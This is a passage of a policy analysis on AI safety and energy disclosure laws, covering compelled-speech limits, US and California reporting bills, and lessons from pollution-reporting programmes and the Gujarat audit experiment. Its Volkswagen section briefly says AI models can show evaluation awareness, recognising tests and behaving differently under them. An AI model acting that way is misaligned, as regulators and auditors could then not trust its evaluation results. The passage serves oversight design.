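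After the emissions ruling, California probably has the better free-speech argument in the xAI case, because a training-data summary describes what a company has already done to make its own product. This is an inference, and it doesn't apply to the trade-secret claim, which rests on a different part of the Constitution.

### How the same reasoning would apply to a safety report

No court appears to have ruled on a law that requires reports on dangerous capabilities. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferences from the emissions case, not holdings:

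| Part of a safety report | Closest match in the emissions case | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a specified test, with the method used | Scopes 1 and 2 | Fairly strong |
| An incident, such as the theft of a model | Scopes 1 and 2 | Fairly strong |
| Whether a model passed the developer's own threshold | Between Scope 1 and SB 261 | Probably defensible |
| What customers have done with the model | Scope 3 | Weak if the developer can't observe the use |
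| How likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe | SB 261 | Uncertain |
| Whether that risk is acceptable | SB 261 | Weak |

A test score is a fact about the past, even if it is a poor guide to what the model can do. "The model broke into 14 of 20 practice networks in two hours each" is either true or false. The choices made in testing limit the score's usefulness, but a developer can state those choices as facts too. The law is more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge if it makes the developer say what the score means.

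The comparison with Scope 3 is imperfect for reports on customers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can record how people use it, so its count of blocked cyberattacks is a fact about its own operations. If the developer releases the model's parameters for anyone to download, it has no such records and would have to guess how people use those copies.

### The case for compelled risk assessments

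California's best argument is that a developer's risk assessment concerns its own product. Governments have long required warnings about dangerous products, and the emissions ruling compared Scope 1 and 2 figures to those warnings to explain why requiring them was acceptable. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit allowed Berkeley to require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure. A developer that reports a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is arguably giving the same kind of information.

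The question is also more technical than the ones in SB 261. Researchers can test whether novices get further towards making a pathogen with a model's help. A developer can answer without taking a position on AI policy, whereas SB 261 required companies to say how climate change ought to affect their strategy. The suggestion in *NetChoice* that governments may require reports on other kinds of risk supports this distinction.

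The alternatives to compelled disclosure that counted against California on Scope 3 work less well for AI. The state can estimate a supplier's emissions from industry averages, but it can't estimate an unreleased model's abilities that way, and only the developer can give anyone access to test the model. A court would also readily accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

### The case against them

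A developer would reply that the reports in *X Corp.* also described a company's own service, but the court still applied strict scrutiny. Commercial speech usually means speech connected to a sale. A confidential assessment of catastrophic risk doesn't offer anyone a product, and most people at risk aren't customers or investors.

A company ordered to assess "catastrophic risk" could also object that the question assumes the state's view, because researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientific bodies disagreed about the danger. A developer could add that some capability tests measure whether a model will provide dangerous information, which makes them more like the judgements about harmful content in *NetChoice*.

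California would also need evidence that the reports work. It could cite measured emissions reductions for Scopes 1 and 2 but had nothing comparable for Scope 3. The first laws on safety reporting are too new to have produced such evidence, and averted catastrophes are much harder to measure than emissions. Intermediate scrutiny could raise the same difficulty, because it still requires a law to advance its aim directly.

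The court suggested direct regulation as an alternative to SB 261. Even if a state may not make an AI developer assess a danger, it can still require safeguards or prohibit the release of a dangerous model. Legislators often choose disclosure because it burdens companies less, so a developer that defeated a reporting law in court could end up facing a stricter law.

The state's case seems to weaken as the questions become broader and less technical. "Did this model help novices complete these laboratory tasks?" is close to a product test. Answering "How much does this model increase the risk of catastrophe?" requires a forecast of strangers' behaviour and relies on uncertain science. Answering "Is that risk acceptable?" requires a value judgement, and a law compelling an answer would probably fail under the reasoning applied to SB 261.

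### Drafting around the ruling

A legislature that wants safety reports to survive a compelled-speech challenge could require facts first: the tests, the conditions, the scores, the incidents and the safeguards in use. Regulators or outside experts could then make the predictions themselves, though they would need the test conditions as much as the scores.

Letting developers use their own definitions and thresholds would also help a disclosure law survive a First Amendment challenge. The court ruled against California in *X Corp.* partly because the state chose the categories. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lower that risk by making developers publish their own safety frameworks. But this makes disclosures harder to compare, so the legally safest approach may also be the least useful to readers.

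A statute should put factual reports and risk assessments in separate sections and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. The Scope 1 and 2 reports are at risk only because a court may decide that they can't be separated from Scope 3. New York and Illinois, which have their own safety laws, are outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there don't have to follow its rulings.

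The same approach would close the gap for developers that rent computers. California could require each developer to report how many chip-hours it bought, on which chips and in which locations, instead of its supplier's emissions. Those are facts about the developer's own purchases, so they look more like Scope 2 than Scope 3. A regulator could estimate the energy use from these figures, as with the AI Act's form.

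However, a safety report restricted to facts can leave out the overall judgement of the people who built and tested the model, who often understand its weaknesses better than anyone who reads the scores. If the law can't require that judgement, a developer could file complete and accurate test results without disclosing its engineers' doubts.

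## Bills in the United States: from voluntary to mandatory energy reporting

California's SB 253 covers a whole company's emissions, while the main energy-reporting bill in the US Congress would cover individual AI data centres. Its sponsors proposed a voluntary system in 2024 and a mandatory one in 2026, but Congress has passed neither.

### The two federal bills

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* (S. 3732) in February 2024. The Senate referred it to a committee, and LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, lists no later action. In June 2026 Markey and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (S. 4727 in the Senate and H.R. 9183 in the House).

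One version gives the leading role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement, and the other gives it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces pollution law.

| | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any developer or operator of an AI system that chooses to | Every operator of an AI data centre above 50 megawatts (MW) |
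| How often | Not stated | Every year |
| Who runs the system | NIST | EPA |
| Checking | No provision | Reports must be detailed enough for the EPA to verify |
| Publication | As far as practicable, "with consideration to privileged business information" | As far as practicable, except confidential commercial information |
| Penalty | None | Possible after six months without a report, with no amount fixed |
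| Federal study of AI's impacts | Within two years | Within one year |
| New money | None | None |

The penalty is weaker than it looks because the EPA could impose it only after seeking corrective action, and only if no report had arrived six months after the due date. The amount would depend on the size of the facilities and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no figures, so an operator can't tell whether failing to report would cost it thousands of dollars or millions. An operator that filed a thin or careless report on time would face a request to correct it but no fine under the bill, although general federal law against false statements could cover a deliberate lie.

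The 2026 bill also gives the EPA a year to finish the study but sets no deadline for deciding what operators must report, which is the step that most needs one. An agency opposed to the law could leave the reporting system unfinished for years without missing any explicit deadline.

Both versions of the bill would have NIST convene a consortium to work out how to measure AI's environmental impacts. The 2024 bill named academia, civil society and industry as members. The 2026 bill adds Native American tribes and local governments, gives every group equal representation, and reserves at least three seats each for tribal communities and for cities or counties that have AI data centres. The tribal and local members would have a reason to press for disclosure of total water and electricity use, which the EU's new label omits.

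The EPA would have to consult the consortium before setting the reporting requirements, whereas the EU AI Act's energy requirement took effect before anyone had agreed on a method. Consulting first should produce more comparable figures, but the bill would not require operators to keep records during the consultation.

### What the EPA could withhold

The 2026 bill relies on the Freedom of Information Act's existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about food stamp sales at individual shops, the Supreme Court held that a company need not prove that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

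Many data centre operators keep their electricity use private, so they would have a plausible claim to confidentiality. The EPA could reasonably reply that the bill requires operators to prepare reports in a form that allows publication, which is hard to reconcile with an assurance of privacy. Officials would at least have to consider which information qualified as confidential, whereas the EU clause makes every figure for an individual centre confidential in advance.

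### A figure for each building

A 50 MW data centre running at full power all year would use 438 gigawatt-hours (GWh), more than four times the energy of the 10^26-operation training run in the earlier example. The 50 MW threshold is a hundred times the EU's 500 kilowatts, although the EU counts only computing equipment. One advantage of a high threshold is that the largest sites are hard to overlook, so the EPA could compile a complete list of them, which no EU country managed for its own data centres.

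The reports would still not show how much energy any one model used. Suppose a centre reports 400 GWh for the year and a PUE of 1.2, and one tenant's servers used 80 GWh to train a model. With cooling and other overheads, the training run used 80 × 1.2 = 96 GWh. The EPA would receive the centre's total and its PUE, but not the 80 GWh, which only the tenant, or an operator that meters each customer, would know. The calculation gets harder if the run spans two calendar years or several sites.

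The bill calls for guidelines on "carbon intensity per task", the closest it comes to a figure for a model. It doesn't define a task, and an operator that rents out space usually can't see what its tenants' servers are doing. The 2024 bill was broader, since it invited developers as well as operators to report and covered the full life cycle of AI models. The newer bill would make reporting mandatory, but it leaves out developers, who know the most about training.

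A rule for models would have to make developers report the energy used by any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. It would also need to define which experiments and failed runs count, and require cloud companies to give customers the metered energy and power usage effectiveness (PUE) for the machines they rent. A rule based on buildings would be useless for safety reporting, because the owner of a data centre usually doesn't know what a tenant's model can do.

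### California's attempt at a figure for each model

One state bill, AB 222, was an attempt to cover AI models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced it in January 2025. It would require developers to report publicly the energy used to train a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222* (2025).

By April the bill covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses to presume systemic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 222* (2025), before using such a model commercially or offering it to others, a developer would have had to publish the megawatt-hours (MWh) used to develop it and the percentage of that energy generated in California. Both figures had to stay on the developer's website for as long as the model was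 in use. The committee proposed adding a yearly figure for the energy used to run the model. It also replaced "calculate" with "estimate", which would have let a developer with incomplete meter readings comply.

Requiring the estimate before release gave the rule more force than a small fine would have. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would not delay its launch to avoid publishing an estimate. Legislators could set the same condition for safety reports, which may come too late to prevent harm if they arrive after release.

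TechNet, a technology trade association, and a coalition of other business groups made four objections:

- Rivals could use energy data to deduce trade secrets.
- Disclosure could expose data centres to cyberattack and espionage.
- Data centres serve many customers and purposes, so isolating the energy used for AI training is difficult.
- The rule would burden this industry in particular without tangible benefit to the state.

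The committee's staff answered the first objection by pointing out that Google had disclosed its total energy use for training language models in 2022 and 2023 with no apparent loss. They also argued that energy use is a poor indicator of a model's quality. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because rivals could still use the figure to estimate training compute.

Opponents based their security argument partly on Virginia, the largest data centre market in the United States, where they said a similar bill, HB 2035, had failed because of national security concerns. The staff found that HB 2035's author had withdrawn it during a subcommittee hearing, and they found no evidence in the legislature's online archive that security was the reason. They added that California already publishes the energy use of large buildings, including data centres, on an interactive map, with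 no reported major security problems.

AB 222 put the reporting duty on developers. The owner of a shared building could reasonably object that the energy used for AI training is hard to isolate, but this objection is much weaker for a developer, which knows its own chip-hours.

The staff's analysis also shows how poor the available figures were. It repeats the poorly sourced claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times the energy of a Google search. It cites 0.14 kilowatt-hours for a 100-word email written by AI, about 400 times the average for a ChatGPT query that Sam Altman gave a few weeks later. Legislators deciding whether AI's energy use is a problem can't do much with evidence that varies this widely.

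By July 2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 222* (2025), the bill had shrunk to require only that data centre owners send the state's utility regulator their PUE, which reveals nothing about any particular model. The committee held the bill back on 29 August, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2025). CalMatters' *Big Tech blocks California data center rules, leaving only a study requirement* reports that most of that year's other data centre proposals also failed. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on water reporting, saying he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements", according to GovTech's *Newsom Faces New Data Center Test as Backlash Builds*.

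### The laws California passed in 2026

A year later Newsom signed seven data centre bills on one day, 21 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026) summarises the governor's announcement. Only some of the laws concern disclosure:

| Subject | Laws | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reporting | AB 1577 | Operators report energy use to the California Energy Commission |
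| Water | AB 2469, AB 2619 | Developers and operators disclose expected water use before they get permission |
| Electricity bills | SB 886, SB 1168, AB 2383 | The utility regulator sets rates so that data centres pay for their grid upgrades |
| Environmental review | SB 887 | Data centres lose blanket exemptions, but projects that meet state standards can get faster court review |

AB 1577 was Bauer-Kahan's second attempt. *AB 1577* (2026), the legislative tracker GovBuddy's copy of the final text, sets the threshold at 10 MW. Operators must file at least once a year, generally with monthly figures for total energy use, peak load, PUE and the capacity of their computing equipment. The Commission can therefore compare energy use with capacity, the check that exposed implausible entries in the EU register. Operators must also report electricity generated on site and the fuel burned to produce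 it.

The public will see much less, because the Commission may publish the reports only in anonymised and aggregated form. Neither it nor a local authority may release the information in a way that discloses energy use for "a specific data center customer". This restriction will probably affect AI training sites most, because when one developer occupies a whole building, the building's total is also that customer's. The law doesn't override other disclosure rules, so the older map of large buildings may reveal more about a particular site than the new reports.

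The law itself sets no penalty for failing to file. AB 2619 is stricter about water. Before applying for its first business licence, an operator must give its water supplier a good-faith estimate of its water use under penalty of perjury, including expected use on the busiest day. AB 2469 goes further and bars local governments from approving a new or expanded centre until the developer has disclosed its water plans and covered the full cost of new pipes, treatment and storage, according to LAist. This gives developers a strong reason to file on time. However, both laws rely mainly on forecasts made before a centre opens, which can be wrong even when made in good faith.

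Opponents repeated much of their case from the year before. The opposition letter *AB 1577* (2026) called monthly reporting burdensome, technologically impractical and a security risk. At a hearing, opponents said that no other state imposed the same requirements. The bill originally followed the EU's reporting standards, but the final version requires one filing a year and omits water. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, still opposed the package. Its complaint that the rules single out one industry has some force, since a steelworks or a chemical plant can strain the same grid, though few other industries are adding demand this quickly.

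AB 1577 may have passed partly because its figures are confidential, but public opinion had also turned against AI data centres. Maxwell cites a July 2026 poll in which nearly three quarters of Californians opposed one in their own community. Still, the rule that would have published a figure for each model failed, while AB 1577 gives the public averages for buildings.

Other states have mostly acted on water and electricity bills. Michigan passed a law on water disclosure in 2024, according to San Jose Inside's *California Lawmakers Send AI Regulation Bills to Newsom*.

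### Federal estimates and a survey that failed

National figures for data centre energy use are largely estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) argued in June that no comprehensive federal study or reporting requirement covered the full impact of AI infrastructure.

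In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to start a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. Miners sued in Texas, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about the agency skipping the usual public consultation. The 2026 bill is less exposed to that kind of challenge because it requires the EPA to seek public comments on its draft requirements.

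### Where to set the threshold for models

Researchers have proposed requiring developers to report the energy used to pre-train any model above 10^23 operations, a much lower threshold than AB 222's. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A related proposal is a standard table of disclosures for each model, which customers could use to compare products.

A training run of 10^23 operations takes about 100 MWh, roughly what ten American homes use in a year. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 10,000 MWh, as much as a thousand homes. If the aim is to protect the grid or the climate, the higher threshold covers the runs that matter and exempts small developers. The lower threshold makes more sense if the aim is to inform customers, since many of the models they choose from are small. It also matches the European Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose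 model, so a company that sells in Europe may already have to document its model's energy use.

Limiting the duty to pre-training is harder to defend. Developers also use computing power for reinforcement learning, and a rule that ignored it would make a model look more efficient whenever its developer moved work from pre-training to a later stage. AB 222's phrase "used to develop the covered model" was better, though a regulator would have had to decide which experiments counted.

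### Prospects in the Congress that sits from January 2027

Bills from the current Congress lapse in early January, so Markey and Beyer will have to reintroduce theirs. Markey's office kept the bill in his later AI agenda, which suggests he will. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Representative Nanette Barragán, who co-leads the House bill, sits on one of the two committees responsible for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) calls the change to mandatory reporting "a live question" for that committee.

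A House majority could probably pass the bill. The Senate is harder, because most legislation needs 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the bill has four Democratic cosponsors there and no Republicans. President Trump could also veto it.

Legislation on electricity costs has much broader support. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 MW pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it in a vote of 57 to 43. Energy reporting would still arguably have its best chance as part of a similar bill, since regulators can't divide grid costs fairly without knowing how much power each centre draws. Such a bill would almost certainly require reporting for buildings rather than for models.

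If the reporting bill became law in 2027, President Trump's EPA would write the requirements and decide whether to penalise anyone. The sponsors could reduce the risk of the agency not acting by setting a deadline in the law and listing a few basic figures, such as annual electricity and water use, that operators would have to report even if the EPA never issued instructions.

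## What older pollution-reporting programmes achieved

No AI energy rule has run long enough to show whether disclosure changes what companies do. Most of the estimated data centres in the EU reported nothing to the EU register in its first round, so its data can't yet show this either. Factories and power plants have reported their pollution for much longer. Research on those programmes suggests that publishing the figures leads to modest cuts in pollution, and that the figures can be badly wrong when companies choose their own auditors.

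### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law that made American factories report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into the air, water and ground. The law did not limit the releases. The EPA published the first figures in 1989, in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

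Investors reacted on the day the pollution data were published. James Hamilton's 1995 study of 436 companies found that they lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day, compared with what movements in the wider market would have predicted. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their reported releases more than others in their industries. But those companies may have cut more anyway if they also had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate.

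Across the United States, reported releases of the chemicals on the Toxics Release Inventory's original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. The inventory's effect is hard to isolate because the reporting requirement applied to the whole country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

Pollution may not have fallen as much as factories reported. The law let factories estimate their releases and didn't require them to install monitoring equipment, so a factory could lower its reported total by changing how it made the estimate. In a 2006 study, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When companies reported large falls, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

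Adding up pounds of pollutants also counts a mild irritant the same as a potent carcinogen. A safety regulator that published only the number of incidents at each developer would make the same mistake by counting minor and serious incidents equally.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

A later American programme does have a comparison group, because it exempts smaller plants. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes each facility's figure. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared the change in emission rates at power plants that had to report with the change at plants that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a recession. Reporting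 plants cut their emission rates by 7 per cent relative to the others. The effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of shareholder pressure.

Companies with plants on both sides of the reporting threshold also seem to have moved some of their emissions to the exempt plants to avoid reporting them. Emissions rose by at least 25 per cent at some small exempt plants, according to *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

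The tonnage involved is small. An exempt plant that goes from 16,000 to 20,000 tons adds 4,000 tons, while a 7 per cent cut at a plant emitting a million tons saves 70,000 if its output stays the same. The shift matters more for the statistics, because the reporting plants are compared with the exempt ones. When the exempt plants' emissions rise, the reporting plants look better even if they have done nothing. Cheap shale gas was also displacing coal in those years, and large plants probably had more coal to displace. For both reasons, the true effect of disclosure could be smaller than 7 per cent. A safety law that applies above a compute threshold encourages similar behaviour, since a developer can plan a training run to finish just below it.

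*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* also reports a rate, which a plant can lower while burning more fuel in total. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues compared whole companies affected by the programme with unaffected ones. The affected companies improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) significantly more than the others, but not their absolute emissions. A data centre label based on efficiency ratios could have the same result.

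Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied industrial facilities in general, not just power plants, and found that emissions fell by 7.9 per cent after the EPA published the data. Facilities appear to have used their competitors' figures to judge their own performance, partly because their owners worried about future legislation. Measurement without publication seems not to have reduced emissions. If Tomar is right, the EU's confidentiality clause for data centres removes the part of disclosure that reduces emissions, because an operator can compare its centre with a national average but not with a named competitor.

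### A programme in limbo

The programme that produced this evidence may not continue. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of source after the 2024 figures, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The proposal would also suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034 (EPA fact sheet, 2025).

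In February 2026 EPA moved the deadline for the 2025 figures from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of its repeal proposal for later. According to Chemnick (2026), *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, about 8,200 large emitters were due to report, and the agency expected to have completed the repeal by October. As of early December, neither a final repeal nor another extension appears to be public, so the legal duty to report still stands. It is unclear how many companies have met it. The environmental group NRDC complained in February, in *EPA Further Moves to Bury Climate Pollution Data*, that the agency had not opened the electronic system for companies willing to file. Some states are expanding their own reporting rules in the meantime, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

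Many oil and gas companies asked the EPA to keep the programme. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, found from public records that the industry was also lobbying to weaken a revised rule on measuring methane. In 2025 a consultant predicted that the revised method would multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten, even though they would be leaking no more gas than before. Safety reporting will often have the same problem, because a developer that improves its tests will tend to find more dangerous capabilities and look worse than a rival that doesn't.

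### Carbon figures in British annual reports

Saeri and colleagues cite an 8 per cent fall in emissions relative to European peers, a figure from a study of the United Kingdom's 2013 reporting duty for listed companies. The British companies' gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts don't seem to have hurt their finances.

Some of the companies had published their emissions voluntarily before 2013. For them the mandate can't have worked by revealing new information, though it may have made their figures easier to compare and put them where investors already look. The main doubt is about timing, because Britain introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in April 2013, which most of their European competitors did not pay. Unless a comparison excludes power stations or adjusts for that price, its estimate of the effect of disclosure will include some of the effect of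 the carbon price.

Tan, Luo and Su extend the evidence beyond the two countries in *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*. They studied many countries and found that mandatory disclosure reduced Scope 3 emissions as well as Scopes 1 and 2, though the effects depended heavily on national context. California lacked such evidence when it defended its Scope 3 rule. Even with it, the state would still have to answer the court's objection that Scope 3 figures are rough estimates.

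Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, calls disclosure laws an overlooked alternative to pollution standards, taxes and tradable permits. A cut of 7 or 8 per cent is a good result for a reporting requirement. It would be a poor result if the aim were to prevent a single catastrophic release, because the average can improve while the worst case stays the same.

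### The Gujarat audit experiment

All these studies compare groups that a law happened to create. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the pollution regulator randomly assigned factories to two auditing systems. Random assignment gives much stronger evidence about why reports are accurate or false.

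Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water and sent the results to the regulator. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them.

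The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half continued under the old system. The others got a new one with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers allocated an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
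- **Re-checks.** Technical staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically within ten days or so. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

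Towards the end of the second year the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might check. Those visits exposed how bad the ordinary reports were. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, and the true share was 59 per cent, as Duflo and colleagues put it in a summary. Most of the invented readings sat just under the limit, where they showed compliance without looking too good to be true:

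| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but some auditors still falsely reported readings, roughly 5 per cent of the total, as the table shows.

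In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants where they had nothing to gain from leniency. The difference was therefore not simply a result of better auditors signing up for the better-paid work. A regulator that responded to the old reports by demanding better-qualified auditors would not have addressed the problem.

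Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the first three together. They find that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay would not improve accuracy without re-checks, and even auditors who were re-checked would still want the client's business next year unless they were assigned to clients.

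About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the usual spread in readings) lower than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. However, those plants had long records of violations, and their readings were probably genuine.

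The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Those plants had more reason to cut pollution because an honest report was much more likely to bring them a penalty. A plant that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost its electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for a plant at more than ten times the limit.

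The reform did not lead more plants to file audit reports. In each of the trial's two years, about 30 per cent of plants under the new system filed none, much the same as under the old one. The trial was also short, and the engineering colleges might have begun colluding with auditors if it had run longer. The researchers tentatively estimate an extra cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, on assumptions they describe as strong.

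### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Even after the reform, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. Volkswagen used software to do the same thing in its diesel cars. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory by running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The software recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls only while the test lasted.

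The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the cars almost by accident. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. California's regulator investigated further, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

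Re-checks like those in Gujarat would not have caught this. The laboratory's instruments were accurate and its staff honest, so a second laboratory running the same test would have got the same wrong answer. Catching it took a different test, under conditions the software did not recognise. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the test, but an AI model can show evaluation awareness without anyone having intended it, so a regulator can't rely on finding a guilty engineer.

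### Which conditions safety reports could meet

Disclosure worked best where the figures were comparable, so that a plant manager could compare tonnages and see who was doing worse. Some facts in safety reports can be compared in the same way, such as whether a developer filed on time, how many outside testers had access and for how long, and how quickly it fixed a reported weakness. Capability scores are comparable only if every model gets the same tasks, tools and time. A government institute could arrange this for a small set of tests, but not for everything a developer measures. When the tests improve, the institute should also run the new version on an older model. Otherwise, as with methane, readers won't be able to tell whether a higher score reflects a more dangerous model or a more thorough test.

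Somebody also has to be able to act on the report. Shareholders did some of this for pollution, since news of toxic waste is bad for a chemical company's share price, but it would be unwise to expect the same for AI. If a developer reported that its model finds software flaws that experts miss, its share price might well rise, because customers will pay for the same ability that alarms a regulator. The public would also see less detail in AI reports than it does about a factory's emissions.

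Gujarat's programme is a more promising model because it didn't depend on the public. Auditors sent their reports to the regulator, and the dirtiest plants responded because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Tomar found that measurement without publication achieved nothing in the American programme, but that programme set no limit on emissions, so officials who saw a high figure had no violation to punish. Confidential safety reports could therefore change behaviour if the law attaches consequences to their contents, such as a duty to add safeguards before release. A law that only punishes developers for not filing a report gives them little reason to do more than file one.

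Independent auditing is the condition a legislature could meet most directly. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, but the lesson from Gujarat is that an outside auditor is not independent if the company chooses and pays it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so a safety law that required this would be unusual. The arrangement would be fairly simple. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign an accredited auditor at a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a sample of the work.

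The first obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms willing to compete for routine work, but few organisations can test a leading AI model well, and some of them may already have worked for the developer. An auditor would also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to get to know a client, which would suit AI better than drawing new auditors every season.

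Paying auditors for accuracy would need more care. Although two honest teams sampling the same pipe should get similar readings, their results may differ when they test a model for dangerous capabilities, because one team may be better at drawing them out. If pay depended on agreement, the better team would lose money for finding something the other had missed. It would make more sense to base auditors' pay on whether a second team can reproduce their result by following their written procedure on the same version of the model, and to add a bonus for any dangerous capability the developer's own tests missed.

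## Laws that require reports on dangerous capabilities, and their first record

Illinois's audit requirement belongs to a small group of laws that make AI developers report on dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, and the EU AI Act has imposed similar duties on developers of the largest models since August 2025. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a developer under any of these laws. California sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by its models, but under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

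### Frameworks, summaries and tests

A law can require a developer to publish a framework explaining how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do if so. It can require a summary of the developer's evaluation results. Or it can require every developer to run the same test under the same conditions, which would make the results comparable across companies.

None of the four laws requires a specific test. The American laws require frameworks and summaries, which affect testing only indirectly. SB 53 allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks, so developers have to run the tests they promised, however few those are. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It still leaves the choice of tasks largely to the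 provider.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, for models developed or operated in New York | Much the same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
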